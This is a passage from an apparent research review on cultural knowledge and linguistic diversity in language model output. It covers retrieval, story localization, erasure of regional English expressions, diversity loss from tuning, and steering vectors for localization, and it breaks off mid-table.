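They turned every entry into text and stored an embedding of it, a list of numbers like those Agarwal and colleagues used to compare essays. Suppose someone requests a story about people eating fruit in China. The system reduces the request to a query, converts the query into an embedding, and finds the five entries whose embeddings are closest to it. In one variant, it also uses the model to check each entry's relevance and discards the irrelevant ones. Finally, it adds the remaining entries to the request, and the model writes the story.

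The second version searches the web instead. A commercial service turns the request into a search query, takes relevant passages from the pages Google returns, and adds them to the request before the model answers. This reaches far more material, but nobody has chosen the pages for their quality.

The material chosen in advance was not very good either. According to one CultureBank entry, people in the UK import, grow and eat fruit, and particularly like tropical varieties. About a quarter of CultureBank and 19 percent of CultureAtlas concern the United States. Cube makes up more than two-fifths of the knowledge base but covers only eight countries, and only one of them, the United States, was among the ten in the experiment. A model asked about Ethiopia or Greece could therefore get nothing useful from Cube.

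### More correct answers, and more stereotypes

The researchers tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions in English. About 34,000 came from BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life. About 2,600 more came from NormAd, each of which described a short scene and asked whether someone's behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

Search was available only for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it improved the model's results on both tests. On the questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3 percent to 74.2 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the best use of the knowledge base. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini without search chose Real Madrid over "coffee", an option that makes sense only to someone who has heard of the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. With search, it chose correctly.

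The knowledge base helped GPT-4o mini with the everyday questions, but across Gemini, GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2, even its best version did not clearly improve on the models alone (p = 0.09). On NormAd, the retrieved text often matched only the country or only the situation. Asking the model to check relevance reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

In a test of about 4,600 questions based on SeeGULL, Gemini also picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. The model reads that somebody is, for example, "a fighter" and chooses among four nationalities, though the only acceptable answer is that it is unsure. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that web text reinforces such associations. Search results may also make a model more likely to give an answer of any kind, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

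### No measurable gain in stories

To test fluency, the researchers rewrote ten of the questions as requests for stories, such as one about a dinner guest who brings a suitable gift. Gemini wrote each story for each of the ten countries in three ways: on its own, with the knowledge base and with search. Nine people from each country read stories about their own country, without knowing how Gemini had produced them, and rated from 0 to 4 how culturally informed each one was.

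The method made no significant difference (F = 0.18, p = 0.827). If the methods were equally good, differences at least this large would appear about 83 percent of the time. There was also no sign that retrieval helped in some countries but not others.

With 90 raters giving 30 ratings each, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a moderate improvement, though perhaps not a small one. A more serious problem is that when Gemini used search, it sometimes summarized what a story might contain instead of telling it. Raters gave these summaries low scores, which may have hidden some benefit from search in the stories it did tell, but this doesn't explain why the knowledge base failed to help.

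The sample stories for Mexico suggest an explanation. Retrieval changed the food but left the stories much the same. Each story had to show people of different ages eating together and behaving well. Without retrieval, Gemini wrote about a meal with *mole poblano* and tequila. With the knowledge base, the meal had *carne asada*, guacamole and *pico de gallo*, and the children played a guessing game. With search, Gemini added *enchiladas verdes* and *pozole*. But all three stories have an older woman presiding over the meal, a Miguel, a lively teenage Sofia and a setting sun, and all three describe the occasion as a testament to something enduring about family.

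All three models in this experiment date from 2024 and are smaller versions of larger ones. A current model would probably tell a story when asked for one, and it may make better use of what it retrieves. The experiment also covered only English, so its results are weak evidence of whether retrieval would help a model write in a minority language.

### Correct details in the wrong place

More recent work shows which faults could be fixed with better facts. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to judge 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, had written the stories in English, or in Portuguese for the Xichangana speakers of Mozambique. The judges marked the words and parts of pictures that affected their opinion, then discussed them in groups.

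The readers accepted 86 percent of the passages they marked as fitting their culture, but many stories still felt wrong to them for various reasons. *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories for Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa readers, none of whom are Zimbabwean. One AmaXhosa story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. A good reference work could prevent both mistakes.

Information about a culture would do less for a story in which only the hero's name is Kikuyu. The name is correct, but a Kikuyu participant felt that it had been "thrown in". Nor would it help with what an AmaXhosa participant called "a story anybody from any culture could narrate", because there is no false statement to correct. The Xichangana group noticed that the Portuguese was fluent but sounded Brazilian, partly because it used the gerund so much. A model needs to learn from plenty of Mozambican Portuguese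 to write it, and a passage about Mozambican customs won't supply that.

Developers who rely on another model to score the stories can miss such faults. Ochieng and colleagues tried five models as judges. For the Luo stories, the models' scores correlated closely with those of the human judges. For the Xichangana stories, people gave an average score of only 24.5 out of 100, while the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. The human judges disagreed about which Xichangana stories were slightly better than others, but they broadly agreed that the stories were poor.

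### One template for 193 nationalities

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can adapt a story to a culture. In templated localization, the model inserts names, places and other cultural markers into a generic narrative. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. If a model keeps the same story and changes only details such as the food, it should be possible to identify the shared story, which the paper tries to do.

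Here are two openings for a Ghanaian children's story about patience. The first is templated:

> Esi planted okra behind her house in Kumasi. Every morning she ran outside to see if it had grown, and every morning her grandmother told her to wait.

Change Esi to Emma, okra to tomatoes and Kumasi to Columbus, and this becomes an American story. The second is holistic:

> The trotro to Kumasi would leave when it was full, and after an hour it still had six empty seats. Esi counted them again. Her mother had stopped looking at the clock.

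A trotro is a shared minibus that often waits to leave until it has enough passengers. If it were a bus that ran to a timetable, Esi would have no reason to be patient. The second opening has hardly any more Ghanaian words than the first, so counting markers would not reveal the difference.

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for each of 193 nationalities, with five attempts at each, or about 600,000 stories in all. For every nationality c, they scored each word w by how strongly it was associated with that nationality's stories. The measure is called normalized pointwise mutual information:

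NPMI(w, c) = ln[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] / −ln p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is the probability of finding the word and the nationality together, and p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. The score is 0 if the word is no more common in stories for Ghana than in the rest, and it rises as the word becomes more specific to Ghana.

Next, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. They then blanked out the highest-scoring words, 1 percent of the vocabulary at a time, until the classifier did no better than chance. For GPT-4o mini, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.005, the level of chance, once the top 11 percent of words were gone. For the other models, this took removing between 9 and 17 percent. These are percentages of distinct words, so they don't measure how much of each story was cultural.

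Finally, the researchers measured the overlap between what remained of two stories by dividing the number of four-word sequences found in both by the number found in either. For GPT-4o mini, the average overlap between stories for different nationalities rose from 1.6 percent before blanking to 2.1 percent after. Some sequences appeared for almost every nationality. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared for all 193, where the blank had replaced names such as Timmy for America, Liwei for China and Arjun for India.

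### How much the template test can prove

It is easy to read too much into the 9 to 17 percent, because Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier only on complete stories, not on stories with blanks. It may have learned to rely on names and ignore subtler clues that another classifier could have used. Such clues did remain after the blanking, since two stories for the same nationality still overlapped more than two for different ones (2.5 percent compared with 2.1).

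An overlap of 2 percent is also small. Most of the wording differed from story to story, and many of the shared phrases may be conventions of children's fiction. Blanking randomly chosen words lowered the overlap between nationalities, which the researchers take as further evidence of a template. But if different words were blanked for each nationality, as the results suggest, the blanks would have broken up phrases that the stories shared. The study most needs a comparison with stories by human authors, because children's stories written by people in Accra and Oslo might also be hard to tell apart without the names and places.

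Another limit is that the method uses nationality as a proxy for culture, so it treats a fishing village and a city suburb in Ghana as the same culture. It also uses word overlap as a proxy for plot, but two stories can follow the same plot in different words, or open with the same sentence and then follow different plots.

The broader claim is still plausible, whatever the right percentage of vocabulary is. Rettberg and Wigers kept finding the revival of tradition in GPT-4o mini's stories, and templated localization would produce that kind of repeated plot.

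Bhatt and colleagues also checked the markers against SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that language models proposed and people from the region concerned and from North America then rated. Sixty-one countries had at least one marker that matched a stereotype. For 19 of these, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average.

The abstract goes too far in describing the markers of those 19 countries as offensive on average, because the average covers only the markers that matched SeeGULL, fewer than 2 percent of any country's total. Many of the highest scores are exact thirds, such as 2.667, which would result if three people had rated a single word. The examples from GPT-4o mini include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh. The model's unusually frequent use of "beggar" in stories for Bangladeshi children is a reasonable concern, but the method can't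 show whether a story mocked the beggar or was about somebody helping him.

### Giving the model a sequence of events

If separate facts only change the details, a model may need information about how events follow one another. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide this information through a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about daily life in a particular country, covering what a person does next, what the action requires and how others respond. They then asked it to fill in the steps between two actions and continue from the second, and repeated this three times.

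A path through the graph describes the steps of a custom in order. In a path about visiting, the guest might arrive, the host offer tea, the guest refuse, the host insist and the guest accept. A list of facts might include only that hosts offer tea and that guests refuse it, so a model working from it could write a scene in which the guest refuses and never gets any tea.

Tonga and colleagues gave such paths to three small models, which wrote short stories in English on 25 subjects for China, Indonesia and Egypt. Two people scored each story from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance. Across the nine combinations of model and country, the average score was 6.7 without help, 7.0 with five separate facts from an existing collection called Mango, and 7.9 with one path. The path raised the score in every combination, from 6.3 to 8.7 for Llama's Egyptian stories but only from 7.0 to 7.3 for Qwen's Chinese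 ones.

These results are better than those of the earlier retrieval experiment, and the small gain from Mango fits the idea that sequence matters. But the paths came from GPT-4o, a much larger model than the three that used them. The small models may have written better stories because they had an outline from a stronger model, and the experiment doesn't show whether paths would improve a model as capable as GPT-4o.

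The gains were also less consistent when the models wrote in Chinese, Indonesian or Arabic, and the graphs were often weaker in those languages. Evaluators judged 57 percent of the English statements about Egypt to be specific to Egyptian culture, but only 13 percent of the Arabic ones. Someone writing about Egypt in Arabic would therefore get less help from this system than someone writing about it in English.

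The cultural relevance scores also may not show whether a model writes like a member of the culture, because they measured how accurately a story reflected a country's traditions, customs, values and social norms. A story full of customs can score well even if no Egyptian would have written it. The story of the two brothers and the phone bill, moved from Accra to Cairo, might score badly even if every line of the quarrel sounded right to someone who lives there.

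## How can a model be made to produce more varied expression?

Retrieval changed the details of Gemini's stories, but the stories were still much the same. Part of this sameness probably comes from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers can change that training, and users can get more variety from a finished model by wording their requests differently.

### Why preference tuning narrows a model's writing

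Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who grade a model's answers for preference tuning favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both responded to the same request and had been rated equally correct. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful overall. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so the more probable answers may have deserved some of their higher ratings.

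Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose several answers are equally good, and the reward used in training includes a small bonus for familiar text. The usual tuning method also penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues show that the best solution then gives each answer a probability of

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

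Here α is the strength of the bias and β the strength of the penalty. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. If writers use the regional word 20 percent of the time and the standard one 80 percent, the model's share for the regional word falls to about 6 percent when γ is 2, and to 1.5 percent when γ is 3. This happens even if no grader dislikes the regional word, because it was rarer at the start.

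Instruction tuning, like preference tuning, can make a model's output less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, whose developers released its intermediate versions. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version, which was trained on the written reasoning of two other models, lost 62 percent of the original diversity during instruction tuning and only another 4 percent during preference tuning. The Instruct version, whose examples came from a wider range of sources, lost 38 percent during instruction tuning and another 23 percent during preference tuning. Both ended with little more than a third of their original diversity.

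So correcting only the preference data would leave much of the loss in place. The result also suggests a risk for small-language projects like TharuChat, where a single model drafted nearly all the training examples.

"More varied" can mean different things. A Nigerian office worker who wants help with an email may want the model to keep her own expressions. A novelist looking for plots wants ideas that differ from one another. A developer serving a region may want the model's answers to vary as much as those of the people who live there. More randomness in the model's output could help the novelist, but it won't protect the office worker's expressions.

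### Keeping the expressions a writer has used

The large rewriting study described earlier found that polishing makes texts more uniform, but it didn't look at regional expressions. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied these in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, using 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English, and 539 in American English for comparison. They also compiled 108 cultural markers from the linguistic literature, of which 52 are Indian, 32 Singaporean and 24 Nigerian.

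Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote every text under three instructions, which produced 22,350 rewrites. A program searched each original and rewrite for the listed markers, and counted a marker as erased if it was in the original but not in the rewrite. The table shows the results for the instruction to make the text "more professional" and grammatically correct.

| Type of marker | Example of a change | Markers in the texts | Erased |
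|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (politeness and relationships) | "Kindly do X" to "Please do X" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic (grammar) | "Discuss about" to "discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Lexical (vocabulary) | "Revert back" to "respond" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that pragmatic markers would be affected most. A model can replace "Respected sir" with "Hello" and still convey the same request, but the reader no longer sees that the writer was addressing a superior. Some syntactic changes are harder to object to, because a user who asks for correct grammar may well want "discuss about" changed. A list of markers can't show which users do.

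The paper's main figure, an overall erasure rate of 10.26 percent, looks far too low compared with this table. It is an average over texts, most of which apparently had no markers. Navneet and colleagues say they excluded such texts, but their sample sizes include all 1,490. With only 624 markers, at least 866 texts must have had none, and counting each of those as zero erasure pulls the average down. The average would roughly match the table if about 325 texts contained markers, with an average of nearly two each.

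The 10.26 percent figure also covers all three instructions, while the table covers only the most destructive one. This doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because the averages reported for the three instructions work out to 9.7 percent. The table is the better guide for someone who wants to know whether a model will keep her "kindly" when she asks it to make an email more professional.

Telling the models to preserve "cultural voice" and regional expressions reduced average erasure by 29 percent, from 11.56 to 8.21 percent. If the rate per marker fell by the same proportion, the models still erased about 38 percent of markers. Much of the improvement came from dropping the word "professional" from the request. A neutral request to improve clarity and grammar, with no mention of culture, reduced erasure by 19 percent, and erasure with the preservation instruction was only 12 percent lower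 than with the neutral request.

Constrained decoding worked better. The researchers tagged the markers in the original and used rules during generation to make the model copy them, which reduced erasure by 47 percent in a trial on 200 texts. Another method generated five rewrites and chose the one with the best combined score for similar meaning and surviving markers, which reduced erasure by 31 percent. Both methods can protect only the expressions on the list of markers, and the same list is also used to measure their success, so an unlisted Nigerian proverb would get no protection and its loss wouldn't be counted as erasure.

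Navneet and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between keeping markers and keeping meaning is a myth. Their results with the preservation instruction support this, since those rewrites stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals than rewrites made with the "professional" instruction. But across the five models, the more markers a model erased, the closer it kept to the original meaning, from Mistral-7B, which erased the most, to Qwen3-8B, which erased the fewest. One possible explanation is that some models quoted the user's text while discussing it, which would leave the markers in place and lower the similarity, but the averages don't show whether that happened.

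A marker can also survive a rewrite but lose its function. In Mistral-7B's rewrites, such "false preservation" rose from 8 to 23 percent under the preservation instruction. For instance, the model kept "kindly" in a sentence where it no longer signalled respect for rank. People who use the word that way are best placed to judge this, but the study had no such judges and relied on existing annotated texts and another language model's assessment.

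### Getting a wider range of answers

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A higher temperature therefore gives rarer tokens a better chance. If the model is choosing between a regional word and a standard one, and preference tuning has cut the regional word's probability from 20 to 6 percent, a temperature of 2 brings it back to about 20.

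Tuning changes the probabilities of whole answers, while temperature acts on one token at a time, and raising it makes wrong tokens more likely along with rare ones. A temperature high enough to bring back a dialect word may also introduce a misspelling or an ending from another language. This risk is probably greater in a small language, where the model gives the correct form a lower probability.

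In verbalized sampling, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for five answers in a single reply, each with an estimate of its probability, and can specify that every probability should be below 10 percent. A program can then choose one of the five, either at random or according to the stated probabilities. The idea is that a model that gives the most typical joke when asked for one will give varied jokes when asked for a range, because a varied set is the most typical reply to that request. The method needs no access to the model's internals, unlike retraining or steering vectors, which shift a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction.

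Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, it produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary requests, measured by comparing embeddings. For stories beginning "Without a goodbye", ordinary requests produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about a friend's farewell email, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

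People noticed the difference too. Thirty raters per task compared pairs of texts and scored them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain, so the probabilities seem to have mattered little. They helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on their value. In its tests on simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the answers within 100 responses when the prompt asked for a list, and 87.2 percent when it also asked for probabilities. The two prompts were about equal for a small Llama model. Someone who wants more variety could reasonably start by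 asking for a list.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (after training has finished), but their experiment supports only a narrower claim. They switched off the Think model's written reasoning and found that its answers stayed just as uniform. That is little evidence about whether asking for several answers at once would help. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, using verbalized sampling, on Tulu 3, another open model. After preference tuning, the model kept 24 percent of its pretrained diversity when asked for poems in the ordinary way, and 67 percent with verbalized sampling. A good prompt can therefore recover much of the lost diversity, but not all of it.

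Asking a model to list answers with their probabilities recovers the variety of the pretraining text. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states this way, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. This result supports the method but also shows its limits for a minority culture. If the web pages link "fjord" to cruises and *Frozen*, a wider range of answers will still mostly reflect those links and may only occasionally mention something else, such as a ferry.

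Developers can also reward variety during preference tuning. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the model writes a pool of answers to each request, and the developer scores each one for quality and for how much it differs from the others. Training then favours an answer that is both good and rare over one that is common and poor. The developer decides what counts as different and how much quality to risk for it. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods that give unique answers more weight in training or reward novelty and surprise directly.

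This kind of training could preserve a regional word if graders rate the answer containing it as good. But an invented word would also score as rare. Graders who don't know the dialect can't tell a regional word from an invented one, so training might reward both or neither.

### Matching the variety in a population

A model's answers can be varied without matching how people speak. For example, a model that used ten regional words for "bread" equally often wouldn't match the speech of a region where nearly everyone uses two of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives different answers in the same proportions as a particular population does. The idea arose mainly in work on opinions, but it applies equally well to words. If 30 percent of people in a region say one word and 70 percent another, the model should use them in those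 proportions.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers with the real proportions. They used seven datasets that their models had not trained on, mostly human ratings and survey answers, and measured the distance between the two distributions, where 0 is an exact match. On survey questions from many countries, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B scored 0.270 and the pretrained version 0.094. Across three models and seven datasets, instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 cases, with the one exception on an artificial task.

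One remedy, Spectrum Tuning, gives a pretrained model a description of a task followed by many answers from the same source in random order, and trains it to predict each one. The next answer is unpredictable, so the model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to how often it occurs. This training reduced Gemma's distance on the international questions to 0.077. Across all 21 cases, the tuned model did better than the pretrained model in 10, the same in 10 and worse in one.

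More recent models have the same problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested four small models, two of them versions of Qwen 3.5 from 2026, on two American surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question would be identical:

C = Σ pₐ²

where pₐ is the probability of answer a. Dividing the model's C by the C for real people from the same demographic group gives a ratio R. At R = 1, the model repeats itself as often as people repeat one another, and above 1 it is too uniform. For words used 80 and 20 percent of the time, C is 0.68. A model that had shifted to 94 and 6 percent would have a C of about 0.89, so R would be 1.3.

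Three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before any extra training. After training on more than about 3,000 answers from real respondents, all four were within 10 percent of the human level of 1 on all three surveys. But training on small amounts of data could move a model further from that level. One Qwen model began close to it, rose to 2.22 on one of the American surveys early in training, and later came back down. In a separate test on computer programs, both Qwen models began with more variety than human programmers, so models aren't always more uniform than people.

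These results are encouraging for a community that can gather a few thousand short answers, such as which word people use for a particular food. They are less informative about stories and letters, which have no fixed list of answers to count. R can also be misleading on its own. If a model used the regional word 80 percent of the time and the standard word 20 percent, while real speakers did the opposite, the ratio would still be exactly 1.

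Someone must also decide which population the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, argues that anyone claiming pluralism should identify whose judgments define success. The choice matters a great deal in small languages. Sutsilvan speakers make up roughly 2 percent of Romansh speakers, so a model that matched the whole Romansh population would write Sutsilvan about one time in fifty. Although that would accurately reflect Romansh as a whole, it would be useless to a Sutsilvan speaker, who wants Sutsilvan every time.

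### Different words, same story

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, doubt that more varied output would match the variety of human expression, because people's language differs with their lives, while a model may only be changing its wording. They also cite research in which models told to write as members of a group captured only the group's average view or outsiders' stereotypes of it.

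The Olmo experiment shows that a model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less so. When the Think model wrote stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained version to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that training had made the model more creative.

Verbalized sampling does better than this because it produces stories with different plots, such as one about a farewell email and another about a dying star. It also made models behave more like people when they played someone deciding whether to give to a charity. The simulated donations were spread more like those of the real participants, although the models still wrote more complicated sentences than people did. The human raters, however, judged only how different the texts were from one another. Sorensen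 and colleagues used a stricter test, asking people whether answers to open-ended requests were valid, but they did not ask whether a member of a particular culture might have written them.

A model can also produce variety that no speaker would. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 linguistic features and found that models varied less than people in four of five kinds of English text. In the fifth, spoken English, the models varied more. By a simple measure of diversity this would be an improvement, but it could equally mean that the models were mixing features that speakers do not combine.

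To tell whether a model uses a dialect's grammar or only scatters its best-known features, researchers have to look at where a feature occurs as well as how often. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing model output with recordings of speakers. One feature it examines is habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be working". Speakers sometimes used it after "everybody", but Gemma, Llama and GPT never did. The pattern is rare even among speakers, so its absence proves little by itself, but enough such comparisons could show whether a model is using the grammar.

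The objection is weakest when the variety comes from the user. A model can't taste biryani, and when asked for five descriptions of it, the model may repeat the same "rich flavors and spices" in different words. The writer who described the Malabar style with date chutney had presumably tasted it, so a tool that leaves her sentence alone doesn't need to invent any detail.

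## What should a model assume when the user names no culture?

The writer who described Malabar biryani had already shown the model which culture she was writing about, but most requests reveal less. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin and got "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are usually green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, they got "green". The model had the right fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to get that answer. Many Japanese speakers, by contrast, answer "green" even when asked in English, though they know that American pumpkins are orange.

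Some requests, such as an explanation of gravity, don't require the model to assume a culture. But a one-word answer about the color of pumpkins, whether "orange" or "green", has to be right for one place and wrong for another.

### Cues and the people they misread

The language of a message is the most obvious cue to a user's culture, but many languages are spoken in several countries. A message in French could come from Paris, Dakar or Montreal, and one in Bengali from Bangladesh or West Bengal in India. If a system links each language to one country, it will probably pick the country with the most text online. This may be why Xichangana speakers in Mozambique got stories in Brazilian-sounding Portuguese. English is an even weaker cue, since many people who speak another language at home use AI in English.

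A service can also estimate a user's location from their internet address, which would distinguish users in Dakar from users in Montreal. But guessing culture from location fails for migrants and travellers, such as a Turkish speaker in Berlin writing to her family. It also works against minority languages, because their speakers mostly live among people who speak another language. An address in Graubünden suggests German, even if the user writes in Sutsilvan.

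Account settings are more stable, and the user may have chosen them. But she has often kept her phone's default language, or picked a dominant language because the menu doesn't include her own. If a Hakka speaker's phone is set to Mandarin, a model can't use that setting to distinguish her from other Mandarin speakers.

Words in the request can suggest a more specific culture, but they may reflect the topic rather than the writer's background. Someone who mentions baklava could be Turkish or Greek, or could be planning a dinner party.

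Migrants and bilingual people are the hardest to serve because no single culture fits everything they write. A woman who moved from Dhaka to London may write to her aunt in Bengali and to her landlord in English, using different forms of politeness in each. In a letter, the reader's expectations often matter more than the writer's origins, but the writer's language, location and origins don't reliably identify the reader.

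Guessing the most common culture can also look accurate while failing the same people every time. If 80 percent of the people who write to an assistant in some language live in one country, a system that always assumes that country will be right for 80 percent of users but wrong every time for the rest.

### The explicit–implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference between the two pumpkin answers the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, they assembled nearly 12,000 multiple-choice questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Most offered one local and one American answer, such as whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey. The explicit version began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, only the language hinted at the country. The gap is a difference between two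 probabilities:

gap = P(local answer | English question, country named) − P(local answer | question in the local language, no country named)

The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 37 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 20 points with 70 billion. For Gemma 2, it was 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 with 27 billion. The larger version of each model therefore depended less on the prompt naming the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya, a small multilingual model, on the Bengali questions. Invalid answers may explain some of that gap, because Aya gave no usable answer to 11 to 18 percent of questions in each category when the prompt named no country.

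The formula changes both the language of the question and the mention of a country, so a model that is poor at Bengali will also show a gap. The choice of questions inflates the gap further, because two of the four sets asked the model to guess the user's city or first name. Choosing Istanbul over Chicago requires no knowledge of Turkish culture when the prompt contains "I live in Turkey".

| Questions | Local answers, no country named | Local answers, country named |
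|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6% | 100% |
| The user's first name | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing cultural test | 75.2% | 86.0% |

These figures are for the smaller Gemma 2. On CulturalBench, which is closer to what a model needs for writing, naming the country added only 11 points.

On many of these questions, the model seems to have had hardly any default culture, though the pumpkin example suggests a firm one. When the question was in English and named no country, the model chose the American answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a version with answers from all five countries, it chose the American one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent from guessing.

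A single word in the prompt can have nearly the same effect as saying where the user lives. Veselovsky and colleagues put a local dish, city, currency or object before each question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, and the gap shrank sharply for every model and language. The words for France included "euro", which some 20 other countries use, and those for Bangladesh included "biriyani", a dish eaten across South Asia. Such a cue helps a user in Istanbul, but it could mislead the model about a tourist who asks what a taxi costs in lira.

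### What it costs to name the country

A developer could name the country in every prompt, even without the user seeing it. The researchers tested how this affects longer texts by giving the models 24 open-ended requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish. They ran each request 30 times in every language, with and without the country, and compared the embeddings of the outputs.

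Naming the country made the texts more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 and from 0.301 to 0.332 for the smaller Llama. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. Part of the increase may occur because the texts all mention the same country. But the requests also included explanations of gravity and photosynthesis, where the country should matter little, so the effect on stories alone could be larger than these averages.

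GPT-4o also compared pairs of Gemma's texts and judged which relied more on cultural stereotypes. In the four languages other than English, it picked the text whose prompt named the country in 12.5 to 22 percent of comparisons, and the text whose prompt didn't in about 1 percent or less. Some increase is hard to avoid, because a text with no cultural content can't contain a cultural stereotype. The pattern still fits the templated stories for 193 nationalities, which also came from prompts that named a nationality.

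### Finding the layers that carry culture

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a way to localize a model's answers without changing the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. To find the layers that matter for culture, the researchers used activation patching, which copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another.

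Suppose an English prompt asks for a common name "here" and offers (1) George and (2) Sergey. The model chooses George, option 1. A Russian translation labels the same names A and B, and the model chooses Sergey, option B. The researchers save the numbers the model computes for the last token of the Russian prompt after one layer. They then run the English prompt, replace the corresponding numbers at the same layer with the saved ones, and let the model finish.

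If they make the swap in an early layer, the answer is still 1, because the later layers draw on the rest of the English prompt. If they make it in a late layer, the answer is B, as in the Russian run. But if they make it between about layers 23 and 30 of the smaller Gemma 2, 2 becomes much more likely. This answer combines the English prompt's numbering with the Russian prompt's choice of name, so the model's activations at that depth carry some information about the culture that is separate from the answer itself.

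### Adding a culture with a steering vector

The next step was to add that information directly. The researchers ran the same questions with and without the sentence naming the country and recorded h, the list of numbers for the last token at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector:

v = mean(h with the country named) − mean(h without it)

As the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this vector at the chosen layer for each new token:

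new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and the researchers often used α = 2, which adds twice the average difference. A vector made only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent, so it evidently captured more than a list of names.

The table compares the three ways of running the smaller Gemma 2. The similarity figures are for the open requests, and a lower figure means more varied responses. The percentages are for the multiple-choice questions.

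| Language and country | Similarity: plain | Country named | Steered | Local answers: plain | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Bangladesh | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 62.1% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| French, France | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 59.7% | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| Russian, Russia | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 55.1% | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Turkish, Turkey | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 56.0% | 91.3% | 70.1% |

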